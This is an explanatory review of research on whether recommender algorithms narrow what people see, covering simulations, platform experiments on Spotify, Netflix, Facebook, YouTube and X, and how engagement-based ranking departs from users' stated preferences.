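*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* proposes "bubble escape potential" as a measure of how easily someone who wants more variety can get it if their feed narrows. The study simulates each user twice. In one version, the user explores by watching some items that don't match their tastes. In the other, the user relies on the recommender, first watching a few of its top suggestions and then choosing by taste alone. Over eight rounds, with retraining between them, a language model (Qwen2.5-14B) simulates 200 users based on real people's histories.

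The score is the number of categories recommended to the explorers divided by the number recommended to the reliant users, averaged over the rounds. If explorers see 12 categories and reliant users see 10, the score is 1.2. A score near 1 means that exploring does little to widen the recommendations, which the researchers interpret as a severe bubble.

In tests with film data, the reliant users' recommendations lost variety over time. Explorers' recommendations gained variety under three of the four recommenders shown, but not under TiCoSeRec, which predicts the next choice from the order of recent ones. More accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores, both in the film data and in a second test with books. TiCoSeRec's top 20 suggestions included the user's next film 25.7% of the time, and it scored 1.24, while random recommendations included it 0.1% of the time and scored 1.35. A model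 that closely follows a person's recent behaviour is good at predicting the next choice, but an occasional departure from that behaviour may do little to change the feed.

The score of 1.35 for random recommendations is odd, however. A random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring should not change what it offers, and the score should be 1. The score is probably higher because the study gave explorers the highest activity level and reliant users the lowest. Recommendations arrive page by page, so users who look at more pages see more categories under any recommender. The score therefore seems to reflect both how much a recommender responds to exploration and how much explorers browse.

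The researchers also replaced between 10% and 90% of each recommendation list with random items. As the random share increased, the score fell slightly, reached its lowest point at about 30%, and returned to its original level at around 70%. It rose above that level only when the lists were mostly random and their accuracy had collapsed. The researchers suggest that mild randomness may accidentally reinforce personalisation.

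A simpler explanation may be that the score is a ratio, and random items add variety for both kinds of user. If explorers see 12 categories and reliant users see 10, adding three to each lowers the score from 1.20 to 15 ÷ 13, or 1.15. The lower score counts as a more severe bubble, even though everyone sees more categories. Mild randomness may therefore have widened feeds while doing little to increase the advantage of exploring. It could also have had little effect on retraining, because reliant users go first to the top suggestions and then to what suits their taste, and may rarely pick a random item.

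The simulated users also differed somewhat from real ones. They matched real users' preferences about 68% of the time, but gave the lowest rating to 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% in the real data. A user who dislikes almost nothing gives the system little feedback that would change its recommendations.

### How much depends on the simulated user

All of these simulations include a theory of how people choose, and in many of them the results depend heavily on that theory. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) presents a simple case in which a user's opinion moves towards whatever the system recommends, and the system recommends whatever suits that opinion. Small initial differences between groups then grow, and opinions drift to the extremes. Occasionally recommending something different weakens the effect, though it may also reduce engagement. The drift follows from the assumption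 that people's opinions move towards what they are shown, which a simulation cannot test.

Boredom counteracts this narrowing. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes boredom as a negative feedback loop, in which more exposure leads to less interest. In the example with categories A and B, suppose the user tires of repetition, so that four times as many videos from a category bring only twice as many clicks. Clicks then grow with the square root of exposure, which exactly cancels the ranker's squaring, and the feed stays at 55% A. If the user tires any faster, the feed moves back towards an even split. Users in Chaney and colleagues' model cannot get bored of a category, and the autonomous choices in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation make people more likely to return to what they chose before.

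Independent search also slows the loop. Suppose one in five of the user's clicks comes from searching, split evenly between A and B, and the system trains on these clicks too. A's share after four retrainings is then 78% instead of 96%, though it eventually settles at about 98%. In this example, the feed gradually returns to an even split if at least half the clicks come from search.

People's consumption can narrow even without a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who don't know in advance how much they will like an item, but who learn something about similar items by trying it. In their example with four items in a ring, a user expects a value of 0 from each and gets 0.5 from the first one they try. The user now expects 0.25 from its two neighbours but only 0.125 from the item opposite, and is also more certain about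 the neighbours. The natural next choice is therefore a neighbour, especially for a user who dislikes risk.

In this model, users learn about good items elsewhere from recommendations, so each person's consumption becomes more varied. Users also become more alike, because the system directs everyone to many of the same items. Winecoff and colleagues warn against reading too much into contrasts between such studies, which differ in their measures, items, recommenders and users. They do note that Aridor and colleagues used an overlap measure similar to Chaney and colleagues' and also found that recommendations made users more alike.

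That finding is the more robust one. It appears in models with well-informed users and with uncertain ones, and in Anwar and colleagues' simulation, where each item has a quality that appeals to everyone. There are exceptions, such as NeuMF on the Amazon data and ItemKNN on Last.fm. Newer designs might also weaken the effect. In the simulations in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, recommenders that generate item codes usually slowed both kinds of narrowing but didn't stop them. Whether an individual's consumption narrows depends much more on the assumptions about habit, boredom and curiosity.

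The loop can also correct mistakes if the new data differ enough from the old. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an intervention gave the system fresh evidence of what people liked, and credits that evidence with better long-run matches between users and content. In the example, if the system showed equal numbers of videos from A and B for a week, both would get equal numbers of clicks, and the next retraining would restore the even split.

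## Whether real users' exposure narrows

Simulations cannot settle whether real feeds narrow, because their results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose. Studies of real users avoid that problem, but they compare personalised feeds with different baselines, and some measure exposure while others measure choices or political opinions.

### Music and podcasts

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed Spotify listening records in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Their main dataset covers about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. They concentrated on paying subscribers because the free version limits which songs people can pick.

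They gave each song an embedding of 40 numbers, trained on more than 850 million playlists, so songs that often share a playlist lie close together. For each user, they averaged the embeddings of everything the person had played, then scored how similar each play was to that average. A high score means the user plays similar songs. By this measure, unlike entropy, a funk song and a Gregorian chant are a more varied pair than two Beatles songs.

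The researchers measured how varied each user's listening was, separately for music the user had found (by searching, for example, or from their own library) and music Spotify had chosen. For the vast majority of users, the music Spotify had chosen was less varied. Users whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to shift away from music Spotify had chosen.

This does not show that recommendations narrow anyone's listening, because people may turn to a radio station based on one song when they want more of the same, and search when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim a causal effect. Their category of algorithmic listening also includes charts and playlists compiled by editors, so the comparison is between choosing songs and letting the service choose. They also found that, among people who played similar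 amounts of music, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify. This does not show that variety makes people stay, because keen music lovers might both listen widely and stay.

An experiment can separate the effect of recommendations from the reasons people use them. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment in April and May 2019 on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For a random group, a neural network used each person's music history and demographic details to choose the ten. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

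Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per person by 28.9%, from a base of about 0.08. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy across 13 categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. But the personalised shelf also persuaded more people to try podcasts, so the two groups of listeners were different kinds of people, and the 11.5% difference is not a causal effect. Across everyone in the experiment, with people who streamed nothing scored as 0, entropy rose by 21%.

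To get round this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group. Their entropy fell by 0.07 nats, close to the raw difference. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people who would have listened anyway and people who needed persuading.

Some of the fall may be due to how podcasts are labelled. Holtz and colleagues split each stream evenly among the podcast's category tags, so a person who streams one podcast scores 0 if it has a single tag and 0.69 if it has two. Tags could matter a great deal because many users streamed very little, and those who streamed because of the personalised shelf averaged about 1.5 podcasts. The researchers say they could not determine how much of the difference came from podcasts with fewer tags.

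Listeners also became less alike. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories differed from the average rose by 6%, and the Gini coefficient of streams across the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64. In most simulations, users become more alike. The baseline helps to explain the difference, because a list of the most popular podcasts pushes everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten shows.

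Other experiments have produced conflicting results on individual variety. Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) found that personalisation on a news site reduced individual variety, even in parts of the site that were not personalised, while Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that adding a recommender left it unchanged or slightly higher but made purchases as a whole less diverse. These studies used different algorithms and measures. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who started using Spotify listened to a larger set of music and, after an adjustment for that larger set, became less like one another in what they played. These effects grew over time, but new subscribers get a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so the recommender may not have caused them.

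### Films and television

Netflix ran a much larger experiment in 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement engineers released during the test. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of two months of improvements.

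The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of every title's squared share. It is 1 if one title gets every play and 0.1 if ten titles share the plays equally. With the updated system, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Both shifted from the most-played 5% of titles to those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, and the less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

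Aridor and colleagues attribute this to how much data each title has. A recommender with only a weak signal about someone's tastes recommends hits. Better models can detect an interest in moderately popular titles from the same records, but the least popular titles still have too little data.

Individual viewers also seem to have watched a slightly wider range of titles. They played 1.2% more distinct titles, while their total number of plays rose by 0.62%. However, the extra titles could all have been in the same genre, and the paper reports no measure of genre variety. A fall in concentration across the whole service doesn't rule out narrowing by individual viewers either.

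An earlier Netflix paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), offers a rough comparison with weaker personalisation. It fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million US users and about 7,000 titles, then used the model to estimate the effects of other recommenders. Going back to matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, would cut engagement by 4%, and recommending popular titles would cut it by 12%. Both would also reduce the diversity of what people watched. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. These are model predictions, although the model's estimates of how viewers substitute one title for another matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well (correlation 0.86).

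On Netflix and Spotify, personalisation spreads attention over more titles than a list of hits does. It is less clear whether personalisation narrows the range of one person's choices, but the Spotify podcast experiment is the best evidence here that it can.

### Political content on Facebook and Instagram

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) compared the effect of Facebook's ranking with that of users' own choices about whom to befriend and what to click. Ranking removed little content from the other political side compared with those choices. The study could not show whether exposure or clicks changed anyone's opinions.

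During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, on experiments that tested effects on opinions directly. The results were published in 2023, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content users saw and lowered engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Companion studies found that content from like-minded sources was common on Facebook and that reshared posts amplified political news, again without detectable effects on attitudes.

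These results are evidence against the claim that the feed was driving people's opinions, at least over the period studied. They are sometimes used to dismiss the filter bubble as well, but they concern attitudes, and the content of the feeds did change.

Asking people about their feeds is a poor substitute for recording what the feeds show. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election. The researchers grouped participants by how they rated statements such as "I feel that opinions in the feed reinforce my existing beliefs". The largest group was younger people who understood that an algorithm shaped their feed but also reported strong confirmation bias. The researchers suggest that algorithms may create an illusion of diversity. A one-time survey cannot show this,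 because it contains no record of what was in the feeds. Only 6.8% of the people who opened the questionnaire completed it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Bots and slanted recommendations on YouTube

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this with automated accounts that first copied real people's viewing and then followed the recommendations.

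The histories came from a panel of 87,988 US users whose desktop browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. They deliberately overrepresented far-right viewers, whose histories made up about 1% of the total.

For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. The first bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second always watched the top suggestion beside the current video, the third picked at random from the top 30 of those suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 sequences.

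On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers but grew with the number of far-right videos in the viewing history. The difference did not change as the bots went deeper into the recommendations, which is evidence against a "rabbit hole" that gets more extreme with each step.

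In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate news. Within about 30 videos, almost none of the suggestions beside the video were far-right. Far-right suggestions lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos rather than 30. A viewer who starts watching different videos can therefore get a different feed, though not immediately.

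Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the real person's viewing and the recommended viewing to the person's own preference. This is reasonable for the 60 videos they compared, but the person's earlier viewing history may include videos that YouTube had recommended. If the system had encouraged a taste for far-right videos months before, the experiment would count that taste as the person's own preference. The results also concern how partisan the viewing was rather than how varied it was.

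The bots have no opinions to change, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 9,000 people for the four experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Participants chose what to watch on a website that imitated YouTube, then answered questions about their views. The researchers made some sets of recommendations more partisan than others, but this had no detectable polarising effect after one session. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Because the researchers set the slant themselves, the results do not show how slanted YouTube's own recommendations are.

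### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment removed algorithmic ranking for people who already had it. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested both adding and removing it on X, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September and paid them to keep to it. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

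The design amounts to two experiments. In the first, some of the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and the rest made no change. In the second, some of the 3,759 people who began with the algorithmic feed switched the algorithm off. The table gives the results for each group. The figures for followed accounts come from a smaller sample of 2,387 people who shared their account names.

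| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
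| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement, based on several survey answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These effects are small for any one person but could matter across millions of users. Party identification did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly moved. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

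Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Engagement fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. A lack of data probably doesn't explain why the two experiments differ, because the one that found no significant effect had three times as many participants.

#### What the algorithm changed in the feed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11% compared with 27%) and larger shares from political activists (27% compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% compared with 42%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% compared with 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones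 (33% compared with 32%). Other researchers have compared feeds with people's stated values to study whether users endorse such differences.

The changes do not fit the usual picture of a filter bubble. The conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm showed them more from the other side. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which for Republicans means more from their own side. With posts by activists, however, the algorithm favoured each group's own side. A single measure of the feed's political balance would not show these differences.

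#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's influence on whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Those activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off.

The researchers checked this by examining the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the study. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment. Among people who switched the algorithm off, the chronological feed did not change significantly in these respects, presumably because they kept following the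 same accounts.

The table fits this explanation. On most outcomes, people who had stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which had all used the algorithm and had similar results. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later switched it off, so the claim that the effect persists relies on comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not alter the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still make these people react differently.

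The effect on new follows was also modest. Switching on the algorithm raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, an estimate based on only 556 people. New follows could keep some conservative posts in the feed, but they may not explain the whole shift in opinion. Some of it might have come directly from posts the algorithm added during the seven weeks.

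In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), outside experts praised the study's design but cautioned against generalising from its findings. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which was conservative content in this setting, so similar ranking could favour other politics elsewhere. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that X keeps changing its algorithm and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts. X has rebuilt its ranking since 2023.

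### How much users' own choices explain

Homa Hosseinmardi, who led the YouTube bot study, argued in the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People* that people "may have viewed the same content, or worse, even without any recommendations". This view has good support. Studies reviewed by Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed real YouTube viewers over many months and found that, on average, they did not watch more radical content over time. What people watched on YouTube also closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web, where YouTube has no control.

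The Netflix model supports a similar conclusion. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people were to watch a title the system had picked for them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. They attributed 51% of the gap to those people already being more inclined to watch, 42% to the recommendation influencing them more than it would have influenced the average user, and 7% to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. By this estimate, recommendations have a large effect, but mainly when they match an existing taste.

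Musical habits are fairly stable too. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the correlation between users' variety scores in July 2018 and July 2019 was 0.56. This may reflect a stable trait of the listener, but a recommender that kept serving the same kind of music could also contribute.

Narrowing is hard to attribute to users' own choices, mainly because their past choices include responses to earlier recommendations, and the accounts they follow may include some that the algorithm introduced. Bakshy and colleagues counted the effect of friendships as users' own selection, which makes sense if people mostly add friends they know offline. On X, where people follow strangers and the feed suggests whom to follow, the same method would count some of the algorithm's influence as users' own selection.

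### What short studies can miss

Most of the experiments were too brief or too restricted for a feedback loop to develop. Liu and colleagues tested a single session. In the Spotify experiment, the ten recommended podcasts stayed the same throughout the test, and the shelf displaying them disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast. The Spotify experiment therefore measured the initial effect of personalisation, before any retraining could add to it.

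A brief change to recommendations can have lasting effects when the recommender retrains on users' responses. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a short-video service wanted people to use it less at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, it raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase continued for weeks after the campaign. The researchers attribute this to viewers' responses, which showed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had been undersupplying, so it kept recommending them. This is evidence that the feedback loop can make a change persist, but not that it narrows exposure, because here it added videos that people turned out to like.

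Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some further support. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study, whereas the Meta experiment found no such effect from a chronological feed. Deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, so we would expect this difference if much of the algorithm's influence remains in the list of accounts. But deactivation also removes everything else about Facebook, so other explanations are possible.

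Some evidence points the other way. The effects of personalised podcast recommendations on how much people streamed on Spotify, and how varied it was, shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended. But Spotify removed the recommendation shelf and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the groups no longer differed in what they saw. Two weeks of personalisation left little lasting habit, but the effect of a year is unknown. The long-term YouTube studies are a stronger objection because they followed people for many months, although they recorded what people watched, not what the system offered them.

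The X experiment strengthens the evidence that an algorithm's influence can persist through the accounts people follow, but only for political opinions on one platform. No experiment described here withheld personalisation long enough to show whether it narrows the variety of what people see over a year. The clearest test would randomly assign new users to a personalised or a chronological feed, because their histories and follow lists would not yet reflect the algorithm.

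## How ranking by engagement departs from what users want

A varied feed can still fill up with posts that its user would rather not see. Ranking by engagement relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, rather than on stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

What people engage with and what they want usually overlap, since most people who watch cooking videos like them. But people also act on impulse. Someone who picks up a phone to check the weather may watch clips for forty minutes and regret it, yet in the log that time can look like enthusiasm. People also react to things they dislike, so a count of replies includes those that call a post nonsense as well as those that thank its author.

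### Two selves with one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled impulsive choice in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their user has an impulsive self, which takes whatever is tempting, and a reflective self, which weighs each item against other uses of the time. The platform in the model aims to benefit users but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading that behaviour.

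A simplified version of the model shows when more engagement means less benefit. Suppose each worthwhile item is worth v to the reflective self. Every item, worthwhile or not, takes time the user could have spent on something else worth w. After each worthwhile item, the next one is also worthwhile with probability q. Otherwise the user has had enough, and further items have no value. A session then contains 1 ÷ (1 − q) worthwhile items on average.

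A purely reflective user would stop there. The impulsive self instead takes another item with probability p, and keeps going until the temptation fails. This adds p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, so:

engagement = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − w) ÷ (1 − q) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

If v is greater than w, raising q increases both engagement and benefit. Raising p increases engagement but reduces benefit. A change to the service that raises both will leave the user worse off if

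w × (extra tempting items) > (v − w) × (extra worthwhile items)

The table uses v = 3 and w = 1.

| Version of the service | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Better videos | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Original videos with autoplay | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Original videos with more insistent autoplay | 0.8 | 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

An A/B test that counted items watched would favour either kind of autoplay over better videos. In the last row, the user would be better off without the service, and their reflective self might delete the app if it realised this.

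Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement is a good guide to user benefit for some changes in content and a bad one for others. A company therefore cannot assign a fixed value to what users gain from a minute of viewing. It needs to find out why people stayed longer, and it cannot learn that from session length.

### How one more term can change the order

The same difficulty affects the order of posts in a feed. Suppose a service gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a guide to mending a bicycle, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it and a 2% chance that they will reply. Post B is an insult aimed at cyclists, and the model predicts a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply.

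- Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.30
- Post B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 = 0.84

The insult scores much higher. Suppose the company then asks a sample of users whether posts were worthwhile, and trains a model to predict how any user would answer. The model predicts a 50% chance that this user would call A worthwhile and a 20% chance for B. The company multiplies each probability by 2 and adds it to the post's score.

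- Post A: 0.30 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.30
- Post B: 0.84 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.24

The guide now narrowly ranks first. Any survey weight below 1.8 would have left the insult on top. A small error in the survey model would have done the same, since B would score 1.32 if its predicted chance were 24% instead of 20%. Adding a survey term helps only if the company gives it enough weight and has enough survey answers to make good predictions.

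### The weights in X's code

This example uses the same ten-to-one ratio as X did in August 2026, when a reply had a weight of 5 and a like had a weight of 0.5. X has since changed several weights. The table shows those Mick found in the early December 2026 release. Mick reads the code with the help of an AI model, so these figures are one user's interpretation.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
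| Reply between users who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Staying at least ten seconds after clicking on the post | 0.385 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Mick gives no current weight for a reply between people who don't follow each other. The extra weight for replies between mutual followers may favour conversations between acquaintances over quarrels with strangers, although acquaintances sometimes quarrel too.

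None of these terms predicts how a user would answer a survey. The "not interested" button comes closest to a stated preference, but it only lets users reject a post. They have no equivalent way to say a post was worth their time, because a like can also express sympathy or agreement.

### Asking people about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 about the posts in their own feeds, to test whether people want what engagement ranking shows them. *PNAS Nexus* published the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in 2025.

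Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

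Comparison with the chronological feed controls for users' choice of accounts, but is not enough to show that the algorithm works against their wishes. A user who follows a columnist might prefer the angrier columns but have no way to ask for more of them. Asking users about each tweet addresses this possibility.

The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary, calculated from the chronological feed.

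| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

According to an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

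Users were dissatisfied with the political tweets the algorithm chose, but they rated its choices slightly higher overall. The tweets made them a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was better at increasing use than at choosing tweets people said they wanted.

The study covers only one moment on a platform that has since rebuilt its ranking, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated about twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired them. The researchers repeated the analysis with a language model's ratings of the tweets' content and got similar results, so the extra anger is unlikely to be the result of participants misreading tone.

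#### What happens if stated preferences set the order

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. They kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the one Twitter's algorithm produced.

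However, the new feed became less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, so participants apparently objected mainly to insults aimed at their own side. Its tweets did not make readers feel significantly better about either side than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm.

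The researchers therefore warned that ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers. They later reworded the warning to refer to content that readers already agree with, which is more accurate because the study examined individual feeds, not who talks to whom. In the earlier version's figures, Twitter's algorithm had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%, so a feed ranked by stated preference could be narrower than the one it replaced.

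How far this would happen on a real service is unclear. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if more were available. In the simulation, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets also greatly reduced hostility without increasing content from the reader's own side. For example, if a user wants to see thirteen tweets and there are only ten places, the system can drop the three most hostile without overruling any stated preference.

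The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people of the user's own race or religion. People may regret favouring their own group in some respects but endorse it in politics.

### Comparing feeds with people's values

Another approach is to ask people about their values in general and then check which values their feeds promote. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security.

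A browser extension collected posts from each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted in "For You". Posts about tradition, societal security and conforming to rules got the largest boosts, while posts about caring and dependability were demoted the most.

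They compared these results with users' own values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average correlation between users' values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.150. The table breaks this down by party and adds the values in posts users reacted to during the following 24 hours.

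| Correlation of users' stated values with those in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The algorithm's ranking was nearly unrelated to Republicans' preferences, and a replication found a slightly positive correlation (0.037). For Democrats, the correlation was clearly negative in both the original study and the replication (−0.199 in the latter). This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm increased the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw. Users of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values.

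#### Are replies to blame?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the gap. Earlier research on the "confrontation effect" found that people sometimes engage more with political content they disagree with. If Democrats reply to posts that offend them and the algorithm weights replies heavily, it will show them more such posts, and they will reply to those too.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but their weight could give them a large share of the total score. Suppose for simplicity that all the other reactions were likes. Replies would then contribute about 42% of the score if each were worth ten likes, and about 66% if each were worth 27, the figure the researchers cite from Twitter's 2023 code.

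The evidence for this explanation is limited, however. The data on users' own behaviour cover 961 reactions by 149 people, and the results for replies are probably based on only about 65 replies. The pattern in the table is also hard to explain by replies alone. For Democrats, the posts the algorithm promoted were further from their values than the posts they replied to, while their likes and reposts agreed with their values, so no mix of these reactions would obviously produce a correlation as low as −0.229. Other signals may be responsible, such as clicks and time spent on a post, which the researchers did not record. The general popularity of posts may also contribute, since the researchers found that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

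The promotion scores also seem to describe how the algorithm tends to behave across many users, rather than how it treats each one. If so, the negative correlation shows that these tendencies conflict with what many people value, but not that the algorithm learned from each person's own replies how to provoke them.

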